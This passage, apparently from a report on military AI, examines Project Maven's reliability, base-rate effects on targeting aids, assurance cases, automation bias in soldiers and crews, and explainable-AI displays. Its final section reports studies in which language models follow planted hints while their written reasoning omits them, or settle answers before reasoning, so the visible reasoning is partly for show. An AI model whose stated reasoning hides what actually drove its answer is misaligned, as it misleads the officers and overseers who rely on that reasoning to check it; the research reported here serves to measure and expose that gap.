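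Retraining can repair some of the damage. When Maven's algorithms failed in Ukraine, the US collected more satellite images, including some of the column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight, according to Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*. Detection scores began to recover. But a retrained classifier may make new mistakes, so the old one's record is no longer enough to show how reliable the new one is. *Safety Case Templates* therefore calls for some new road testing of every version of a driverless car's software. The Ukrainian news site Hvylya reported that engineers could update Maven's code in a single day. If they changed the classifier daily and didn't count trials of earlier versions, they would need 2,995 new failure-free trials each day to keep claiming 99.9 per cent reliability.

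### When targets are rare

Even a correct reliability figure can mislead a commander if few of the objects in view are targets. Suppose an aid scans 100,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. It flags 99 per cent of the targets (its sensitivity) and leaves 99 per cent of the non-targets unflagged (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 non-targets | 999 | 98,901 |

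The aid has judged 99 per cent of the objects correctly, but only 99 of its 1,098 alarms (9 per cent) are right. By the threshold C/(B + C), striking on an alarm alone would make sense only if the harm of a wrong strike were less than a tenth of the benefit of a correct one.

A test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets would not reveal this, because 99 per cent of the alarms would then be right. For 99 per cent of the alarms to be right among the 100,000 objects, the aid could raise only one false alarm, a specificity of 99.999 per cent. To demonstrate that specificity, testers would need to run the aid on about 300,000 non-targets without a false alarm, according to the rule of three.

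The aid may still be very useful if people examine every object it flags. They would have 1,098 objects to examine instead of 100,000, and the aid would miss only one target.

Maven produced many false alarms from the start. In Somalia its algorithms picked up everything, Manson told Hendrix, and the analysts soon stopped using them. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports that in the same period an algorithm was about 80 per cent accurate a week into combat trials in the Middle East. The figures come from different theatres, but both could be true of a single system if the first is a share of alarms and the second a share of objects. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten wrong detections for every square kilometre it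 assessed, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

### Assurance cases and readiness levels

Since testers cannot run enough trials for every situation, they can combine trials with other evidence in an assurance case. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system is true. The framework comes largely from the Pentagon's AI office, and its main claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope". For the sergeant's classifier, the case might include 2,995 clean trials over desert, records of where the training pictures came from, the results of attempts to fool it, and a rule against using it over snow.

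An assurance case ties a reliability figure to the conditions in which it applies. It can also expose dangers that specialists miss when each group checks only its own area. Kapusta and colleagues describe security testers who check for ordinary software flaws while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without asking whether someone could make it swerve by showing its camera a doctored image.

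But the argument cannot replace missing trials. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testing may require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, and that no system is risk-free. They call a system "assured" when the relevant people are confident enough in the main claim and have accepted the case for it. Those people could be satisfied too easily, especially if they are in a hurry to field the system.

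The framework also requires transparency about evidence, so that testers, operators and senior officials can see which data and analyses support the claims. A commander could inspect all of this evidence even if nobody could tell how the classifier reached a particular label. The performance view therefore also requires some disclosure, because users have to be able to see where the performance record came from.

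Readiness levels are a cruder way to decide when a technology is fit for use. The Pentagon's Technology Readiness Levels run from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the system has been proven in its operational environment. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model could reach level 7, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They would add five criteria: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness. A system would need to meet a minimum standard on each.

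Two of these address the problems of testing. Data readiness concerns whether the training and test data suit the mission. Justified confidence requires evidence from varied and hostile conditions, possibly thousands of simulated sorties, and a decision on whether the remaining error rate is tolerable. Browne and Bailey say complete confidence is impossible and they want justification instead of perfection. This is a sensible rule for buying equipment, but it means giving up the demand for near-absolute reliability in every situation.

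### Fielding in stages and monitoring in use

A force can also gather evidence by using a system where mistakes matter least. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article on military ethics, recommends certifying only some of a weapon's functions at first, then gradually allowing it to do riskier tasks unsupervised, much as hospitals do with trainee doctors. Testers would repeat some of their tests in each new environment.

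Aviation relies on similar reasoning. According to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014), an airliner might make 1,000 test flights before certification, while aircraft of its type later make 100 million or more. Regulators cannot have evidence for all of those flights in advance, but they initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet's operation. Six months without a failure then supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet.

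This works only if use grows slowly compared with the record. Suppose someone starts with no reason to favour any error rate over another, and then sees n uses without an error. They should put the chance that the next m uses are also error-free at (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 3,000 error-free uses, the chance of another 300 is 91 per cent, and the chance of another 3,000 is 50 per cent.

Use of a system can increase suddenly when a war starts. If a force had used a system 3,000 times without an error and then used it 5,000 times in one day, the number of targets Maven can reportedly handle daily, the chance of a day without errors would be about 38 per cent. Even that figure assumes that conditions have not changed since the record began, which may well be false on the first day of a war.

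Monitoring a system in use helps because it draws on real conditions and can catch a decline that no test predicted. Maven had 1 billion detections in its data store by mid-2025, according to Hvylya, but a detection is evidence of reliability only once someone has checked whether it was right. Commanders would learn more about Maven's reliability in one theatre from a random sample of 3,000 detections there, each checked against independent evidence, than from 1 billion unchecked detections.

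Operators' approvals are a poor substitute for such checks. Kraus recounts that one officer described agreeing with Maven's algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the programme counted each acceptance as a success, it would be measuring how often operators relied on the algorithm rather than how often it was right. The sergeant's classifier would then have scored 95 per cent on a night when it was right 80 per cent of the time. Faster operations make proper checks harder, and GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, reports that the ability to verify or cross-check Maven's work is already eroding.

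Outsiders are even less able to test reliability, because the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Airwars counted at least 25 civilian deaths from 64 alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017, and at least 79 from 153 strikes in the two years after. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. But President Trump had designated part of the country an "area of active hostilities" shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the figures can't show whether Maven made targeting better or worse.

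Even with full access, a monitor would have to decide what counts as an error. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The men inside were farm labourers on their way home, according to Shabibi. Two died, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. A monitor that scored only detections would count this one as correct because the vehicle was real.

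## What do soldiers and officers do with an aid they believe is reliable?

Most soldiers never see the test results for the systems they use. They hear that a system has passed its tests and decide how far to rely on it. In an experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, cadets followed advice more often when they heard that its source was well tested, and they resisted wrong advice better than members of the public did. But older research on automation found that people check an aid less when it is consistently right, so they miss more of its errors.

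### Cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. The cadet then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could keep or change the first answer. Each adviser was described either as having "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions" or as still going through both. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten real ones. Cadets received no advice in about one in nine of the real rounds.

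The researchers call this label "confidence", but it is evidence of performance. It did not show the cadets how the adviser had reached its answer, or how uncertain that answer was for the aircraft in the picture. The adviser had no confidence indicators of its own, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) said that cadets were more likely to look at "the tool's own confidence indicators".

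For comparison, the researchers used 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, drawn from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) had already analysed that survey. The task and labels were the same.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
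| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The first two rows cover only the five easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for a participant to check the advice. They are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice, so the first row understates how often automation bias occurred. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate a rate of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge and opinions of AI.

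The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count these cases as algorithm aversion and conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But the advice was right only about half the time, so the 44.4 per cent of all rounds in this row is about 89 per cent of the rounds with correct advice. Cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right are unlikely to have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many must already have had the right answer, so they had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

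A rough calculation suggests that the cadets made better use of correct advice. If both groups were as accurate on their own in the real rounds as in practice, cadets started out wrong in 23 per cent of the rounds with correct advice and accepted the AI's correction in about half of those. The public started out wrong in 48 per cent and accepted the correction in about a fifth of those. These shares are only approximate, because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but they cast doubt on the conclusion that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

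The public's practice score is a problem for the whole comparison. Guessing between "friendly" and "hostile" would give about 50 per cent, so many of these people apparently could not do the task. Deferring to an adviser is sensible for someone who is guessing, even if it sometimes produces what the researchers count as automation bias. The gap between the groups did remain after adjusting for practice scores. But knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, so it is unclear what made the cadets better at resisting it.

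### What the label did

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was labeled well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the labels. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets' trust was well calibrated. The cadets were right to take testing into account, given what they knew. But the experiment randomized whether each piece of advice was correct, so the advisers labeled well tested were no more accurate than the others.

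A label calling a real system reliable would usually be informative. But a classifier could get that label by performing well over desert and keep it when used over snow, where it might perform worse. The cadets' behaviour suggests that officers like them would then rely on the classifier too much. Responding to evidence of performance is useful only if someone keeps that evidence up to date.

In Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey of 9,000 adults, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of rounds with advice, and the well-tested label raised the figure for AI advice by only 1.7 percentage points. Those with perfect practice scores changed their answers in about 20 per cent of rounds with well-tested AI and 16 per cent with AI still in testing, while those who had done badly in practice barely distinguished between the labels. The West Point cadets were good at the task, so their attention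 to the label may reflect skill at recognising aircraft more than military training.

People with above-average trust in AI in general relied on the algorithm substantially more if it was well tested, while those with below-average trust paid little attention to whether it was. If soldiers are similar, a good test record will have the most influence on those who already trust AI.

Horowitz and Kahn also found that the probability of switching answers after AI advice varied with people's knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least, rose to 25 per cent in the middle, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident. But this measure counts switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so it can't establish whether people relied on the advice too much, only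 how much they relied on it.

Several limits apply to the West Point comparison:

- The two surveys took place three years apart, on either side of the arrival of ChatGPT. The researchers argue that this matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology.
- The experiment could not detect errors of omission, because participants never had to act without a prompt.
- The paper gives two sets of figures for how often people changed their answers. The text puts it at 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public, and the summary tables at 14 and 23 per cent. The cadets switched a little over half as often as the public on either measure, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.
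- Fewer than half of the cadets invited to take part did so, for a tiny amount of course credit. None of them was tired or under fire.

### What senior officers say they want

More senior officers help decide which systems a force adopts and on what terms. Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 and published the full results in January 2026. In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, he reported that almost 100 gave usable answers and described them as a convenience sample that does not represent the US military.

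The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which participants rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so that a researcher can estimate the effect of each feature separately. Every officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. The descriptions varied in platform, purpose, precision, autonomy, civilian deaths, soldiers saved, contribution to the mission, regulation, and which other country had adopted the technology. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25 on the new one.

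| Change in the description | Average effect on trust (0 to 1 scale) |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a human | −0.09 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Highest level of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −0.31 |

Precision mattered to officers' trust, but human control and outside regulation mattered almost as much, and a high civilian death toll mattered far more. Officers trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so more human control did not always increase trust. Neither the type of platform nor which other country was using the technology made a clear difference.

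These officers did not require near-absolute reliability before placing any trust in a system. Their average rating was 0.59 for systems with moderate precision and 0.70 for those with maximum precision. One officer set a minimum, writing that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". By the threshold C/(B + C), even 95 per cent is enough only if the harm of a wrong strike is less than 19 times the benefit of a correct one.

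The survey measured only what officers said about imaginary systems. None of them received advice or had to act on it. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those a government makes in a crisis. But the survey described technology for fighting a war, and the article for the Modern War Institute discusses it as a study of trust on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably apply similar considerations at every level, but the survey did not test that.

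A month later Lushenko asked the same questions of nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities. They reported more trust than the senior officers did, and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially ones that contributed a lot to the mission. The West Point cadets seemed more cautious, but that study tested whether they followed wrong advice, while Lushenko measured reported trust. On the West Point questionnaire, the cadets reported slightly more general trust in AI than the public did (an average of 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet they followed wrong advice less than half as often.

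### Why people check a reliable aid less

The aircraft experiment could not show how reliance develops with experience, because it lasted about 12 minutes and participants got feedback only during practice. Other experiments have let people get used to an aid. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people consistently made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

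One explanation is that checking takes effort and helps only when it uncovers a mistake. An operator whose classifier is right 99.9 per cent of the time soon learns that checking almost never finds one, and he usually has other things to do. If an aid's accuracy varies, its operator continues to have reason to check.

People may rely too much on an aid even when they know they shouldn't. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes Jon McNeill, who was president of Tesla when he tried its Autopilot in 2016. It seemed to drive flawlessly, and he wrote, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with emails and calls, which he admitted in the same message was not a recommended use.

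Teams can become careless in the same way. Michael Hay, a US Army research psychologist, describes NASA flight-deck experiments in an article for the Modern War Institute. Crews whose electronic checklists included automated cues followed the cues even when the cues were wrong, and talked less before deciding than crews with paper checklists. A second person in the cockpit is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, but is less likely to do so if both assume the machine has already checked.

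Long reliance can also erode the skill needed to take over. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot shut off over the Atlantic. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* attributes this partly to confusing alarms, but also notes that automation gives pilots fewer chances to practise flying in difficult conditions.

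The philosopher John Zerilli concludes that a system can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. This could mean that each remaining error is more likely to get past the operator, which follows directly from the research on checking. It could also mean that more errors get past the operator in total, which depends on the numbers. If the aid is wrong in a share e of cases and the operator misses a share m of its errors, the share of all cases that end in an uncaught error is e × m. Some invented figures show what can happen:

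| Share of the aid's answers that are right | Errors in 1,000 answers | Share of errors the operator catches | Uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 97% | 30 | 10% | 27 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 70% (the 99% aid after conditions change) | 300 | 10% | 270 |

Improving the aid's accuracy from 90 to 97 per cent makes the results worse, because the operator's vigilance falls faster than the aid's error rate. Improving it to 99 per cent makes the results better than at 90 per cent, although the operator catches hardly any of the aid's errors.

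Complacency can do only so much damage while conditions stay the same. An operator who misses 20 per cent of the aid's errors can at worst come to miss all of them, five times as many. So if developers cut the aid's error rate to less than a fifth of what it was, fewer errors get through even if the operator stops checking altogether. The operator also stops overruling correct answers by mistake. This is a strong reply to Zerilli in defence of very reliable systems, and it supports demanding near-absolute reliability rather than merely good performance.

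The reply fails when conditions change. In the last row of the table, the aid's accuracy has dropped to 70 per cent, and an operator who still catches only a tenth of its errors lets 270 through, compared with 60 for one who kept catching 80 per cent. The complacent operator may eventually notice something is wrong, but this could take a long time if nobody tells him how his decisions turned out. An excellent record in familiar situations can therefore make people less prepared for new ones.

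### Patriot and Vincennes

Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). The system had a good record until then.

Patriot also did well in that war against the targets it was meant for. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably so. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. Two wrong engagements in 41,000 sorties would be an excellent error rate on a test range, but the two aircraft were 2 of the 11 targets in the board's account.

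The board said the way the Army used Patriot was one of the causes. The system worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. That would suit a heavy missile attack, when people have no time to consider each target, but it was a poor fit for a sky full of friendly aircraft. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training consisted of rote drills. In some of the incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement of a target that it had misidentified. Officers had also lost some of their ability to keep track of other aircraft after 12 years of training mainly for ballistic missiles, according to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

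The shootdowns are a common example of automation bias, but it is doubtful that the crews could have seen much for themselves. According to the board, the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, and data links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield. The board also said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. A more suspicious crew might have held its fire, but would still have had little to check the system against.

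While fighting Iranian vessels in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, the cruiser's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They had received warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

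Accounts differ on what the crew did with the correct data. *What is Human in Judgment?* says that they rejected it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which has the same lead author, says only that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The difference matters because seeing a good system's record might help a crew that distrusts it, but would do little for a crew that misread the screen under stress.

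Patriot and Aegis have similar capabilities, including firing without human input, but the Army and Navy used them differently. The Army tended to accept Patriot's decisions, while the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that neither policy eliminates accidents. It illustrates the Navy's attitude with a training manual that warned of faulty identification equipment. The manual dates from 1991, however, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

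Two accidents also can't show which policy is safer. That would require knowing how often Patriot crews were right to follow the system and how often Aegis crews were right to overrule it, and such successes rarely lead to an investigation.

### Can training solve the problem?

Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the West Point results suggest training could reduce automation bias in the armed forces. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". But Horowitz and his colleagues compared two groups that differed in many ways besides training, including their skill at the task, and did not test any training course. Horowitz also said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

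A better test would randomly assign some cadets to receive the training and then compare how both groups handled the same advice. But a cadet who resists wrong advice at a desk may still accept it after two nights without sleep. Hay wants the Army to run experiments at its combat training centres, where researchers could vary fatigue, stress and the pace of operations. He points out that nobody yet knows how automation bias will affect Army units in combat.

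He also identifies a motive for following the software that lessons about AI might not change. A commander who follows his own judgment and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the software and is wrong can say he used the most advanced tool available. If an army punishes the first commander more severely, officers have a reason to accept the software's advice even when they doubt it.

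After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board wanted changes to software and displays as well as training, so that operators would have more control over what the system did. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes an earlier assessment that found the main human failing was the loss of effective control, meaning that operators no longer really decided whether to fire. It recommended that the Army reconsider how much expertise a Patriot crew needs. This is more demanding than adding a course on trust, because an expert crew takes years to develop and much of the appeal of a reliable system is that fewer and less experienced people can use it.

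The research on checking suggests a cheaper measure. If people stay alert when an aid's accuracy varies, trainers could plant errors in exercises so that operators regularly catch some. But exercises made up only of planted errors could teach crews to distrust the system and overrule it even when it correctly identifies an airliner. Trainers would also need to include cases where the system is right and the crew's first impression is wrong.

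## What can a system show of its workings, and is what it shows true?

An operator who has caught planted errors in training knows that his system sometimes fails, but not whether a particular label is wrong. To judge that label, he needs to see something of how the system reached it. Designers have good ideas about what to show him, but it is much harder to make sure that what they show is true.

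### The Army's three levels

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the US Army research laboratory's scheme for such displays, known as the SAT model. They adapted Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next. The SAT model lists what software must display for its operator to do the same with the software itself. An invented display for a supply convoy shows the levels:

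| Level | What it covers | On the convoy display |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current actions and plans | The software's state, goals and proposed actions | Twelve trucks at the depot; goal of reaching the brigade by 06:00; a dashed line along a 62 km northern road |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it proposes this, and the constraints it considered | The southern road is only 48 km, but hills block radio contact for 9 km of it, and the plan must keep contact |
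| 3. Projected outcomes | Expected results, chance of success and uncertainty | Arrival at 05:20, probably between 04:50 and 06:10; a yellow mark on the weather report, which is nine hours old |

The convoy's commander has orders to keep radio silence, but the software doesn't have this information. She tells it to ignore radio contact, and it now recommends the southern road, which would get the convoy there about half an hour earlier. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes this kind of correction in general terms, and points out that an operator who cannot see the reasoning may never realise that a plan serves an unimportant constraint.

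Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate and think that an operator short of time may need only levels 1 and 3. With only those two levels, the convoy commander would have seen a workable plan and a good forecast, and nothing would have prompted her to ask about the radio.

Chen and colleagues also collect ways to make the information quick to read. For instance, a display can use larger icons for the vehicles that would arrive soonest and fade those without the right equipment, so an operator can quickly see why the software did not choose the nearest one. But each addition to the display takes time to read. They also do not expect transparency to raise trust in every case, since a display that reveals a system to be unreliable should lower it.

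The SAT model suits software whose reasons people can list. An early application was the Autonomous Squad Member, a robot that carries supplies for infantry. Its planner uses explicit goals, actions and constraints, such as rough ground that might overheat the robot, so a display can take the reasoning directly from it. A trained network that labels vehicles contains no such list, so someone has to construct the level 2 display from millions of numbers. The model includes no test of whether that display is correct.

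### Kinds of explanation

The simplest thing to disclose is provenance, or where the data came from. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) lists citing sources and marking exceptions and corrections among display techniques. An operator who sees that a picture is three weeks old can reject the system's label for it without understanding the software. Provenance does not show what the system did with the data. A date can also mislead, for example if a clerk copied an old survey into a new file last month.

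A coloured overlay on an image, like the one on the hostile vehicle, or a list of input weights indicates what counted most towards one answer. If the colour falls on the mud, there is good reason to doubt the label. Colour on the gun barrel is weaker evidence that the label is right, because the overlay doesn't show how the network combined the barrel with everything else. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites a study in which after-the-fact methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. An untrained model has learned nothing, so an explanation that makes it look sensible must be wrong.

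Overlays and weights of this kind are local: they explain one answer at a time. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that common local explanations are uninformative without strong assumptions about the system. For example, two classifiers might put the same weight on the barrel in one picture, even though only one of them would also label a truck carrying drainpipes hostile. The paper conjectures that a system can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is already simple.

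A stand-in model, or surrogate, is a simpler model that engineers fit to the original model's answers. It might be a short decision tree that labels a vehicle hostile if it has tracks and a gun barrel. As *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) explains, a stand-in can approximate the original either around one case or overall. It gives people a rule they can read, but doesn't show them what the rule leaves out.

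Other models need no separate explanation because people can read the model itself. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) includes linear models, decision lists, decision trees and scoring systems in this group, provided they are small enough. A scoring system for vehicles might give three points for a gun barrel and two for tracks, and label anything with five points hostile. If the system mistook an excavator's arm for a barrel, it would wrongly label the excavator hostile, but the operator could see that the label came from the supposed barrel and the tracks. The operator still could not see how the software found a "barrel" in the picture, and would have to trust that the points were sensible.

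Many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they answer. This can expose a false assumption or a slip in arithmetic, and it is much easier to read than a coloured overlay. But the text is also an output of the model, and it may omit how the model actually reached its answer.

### How a stand-in can miss every failure

Fidelity is the match between an explanation and what the system computed. For a stand-in model, the usual measure is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the original. That share can be high even if the stand-in is useless for finding faults.

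Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 vehicles as hostile or not hostile and gets 50 wrong, and its stand-in agrees with it on 950. Everything depends on where the 50 disagreements fall:

| Where the disagreements fall | Classifier's errors that the stand-in reproduces | Stand-in's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All on the classifier's errors | 0 of 50 | 100% |
| Spread evenly over all cases | 47 or 48 of 50 | About 90% |
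| All on cases the classifier gets right | 50 of 50 | 90% |

Fidelity is 95 per cent in every row, but in the first row the stand-in reproduces none of the classifier's failures. Because there are only two possible labels, it labels those 50 cases correctly, so an engineer who studied it would find nothing wrong. This could easily happen. If the classifier responds to tracks, barrels and mud, and the stand-in is too simple to include mud, the two will disagree about muddy buses, which are the cases the engineer needs to know about.

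Let e be the classifier's error rate and f the stand-in's fidelity. The two disagree in a share 1 − f of cases. If as many of these as possible fall on errors, the share of errors that the stand-in reproduces is only

1 − (1 − f)/e,

or zero if 1 − f is greater than e. To be sure of reproducing at least nine-tenths of the errors, engineers therefore need a fidelity of at least 1 − 0.1e. That is 99.5 per cent for a classifier that errs in 5 per cent of cases, and 99.99 per cent for one that errs in 0.1 per cent. The more reliable the system, the more exact a stand-in has to be before anyone can count on it to reveal the remaining faults.

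Showing a fidelity of 99.99 per cent takes about 30,000 cases without a disagreement, by the formula for error-free trials. These trials are much cheaper than reliability tests, because engineers only have to compare two answers and don't need to know which is correct. They could use unlabelled pictures taken that morning in the theatre where the system is working.

The stand-in may be more useful as a second opinion than as an explanation. If the screen showed both answers, their disagreements would flag exactly the 50 errors in the first row but 50 correct labels in the last, and the operator would not know which row applied.

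Even perfect agreement between the two models' answers would not show that they work the same way. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that after-the-fact explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to its reasoning. For example, a stand-in that recognized vehicles by their tracks could match a classifier that relied on desert camouflage in every test, then disagree with it once the enemy repainted its vehicles.

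### Does written reasoning reflect what the model computed?

Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with public weights, first without a hint and then with each of six hints towards a wrong answer, for 41,832 runs in all. One hint cited the opinion of a Stanford professor, and another claimed that the model had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation. Five of the six hints added text to the question, and with these the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models, and model size made little difference.

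The models acknowledged a hint 79.4 per cent of the time when it supposedly came from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 53.9 per cent of the time when it came from the professor and 35.5 per cent when it was presented as their own earlier answer. This is a concern for a headquarters, where people defer to rank. If a prompt mentions that the general prefers the northern road, a model might recommend that road for that reason but cite only fuel in its explanation.

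The measured rates of acknowledgement depend on the method. Classifying the same 10,276 cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found 74.8 per cent, whereas Yanda Chen and others had found 39 per cent in 2025. They also found 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two studies.

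What people learn also depends on which part of the output they read. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 per cent and zero, so an officer who read only that model's recommendation would not have learned of the hint from it.

A model may also have settled on its answer before it writes most of its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small models that predict a larger model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with another language model that read only the text written so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the probes could predict the answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B well before the text-reading model could. On graduate-level science questions, the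 probes and the text-reading model improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, but a gap remained for GPT-OSS-120B.

Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as a probe was confident of the answer. This cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy, so much of the reasoning on easy questions was for show. But the text backtracked or changed course almost only in responses where the probes also found large shifts, so visible hesitation usually reflected real uncertainty.

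Tests of individual written steps support the same conclusion. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 frontier models on simple tasks, including judging the sentiment of a text and school mathematics. For the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 per cent of the written steps were necessary to the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model built to reason at length, the figure was 54 per cent on the mathematics. An unnecessary step is not necessarily false, since a model that can solve a sum at once may still write out the correct working.

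A commander with little time might hope to check only the steps that decided the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether anyone can pick these out by reading. They measured a step's importance by its "advantage":

advantage = P(same final answer, continuing from after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it).

Each probability is an estimate from 50 continuations that the model wrote from that point. In one solution to a geometry problem, the model twice interrupted its working to write a question about whether it had made an error. The first question made no difference to the probability, and the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. Steps that mattered were rare, making up about 2 per cent of those the smallest model wrote.

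Other language models could not reliably find these steps from the text. The best scored about a ninth of what was achievable given the noise in the measurements. Models trained for the task reached about half the achievable score on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent on those that ended in a right one. The solutions came from small models working on mathematics, so these results may not hold for larger models that write military plans.

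In a separate test on 100 moral judgments, Du and colleagues found at least one important reasoning step in 58 per cent of a small model's normal responses. When the prompt included a hint, the figure fell to 15 per cent. The hint had usually settled the answer before the reasoning began, so even a careful reader would have been checking steps that did not affect the answer.

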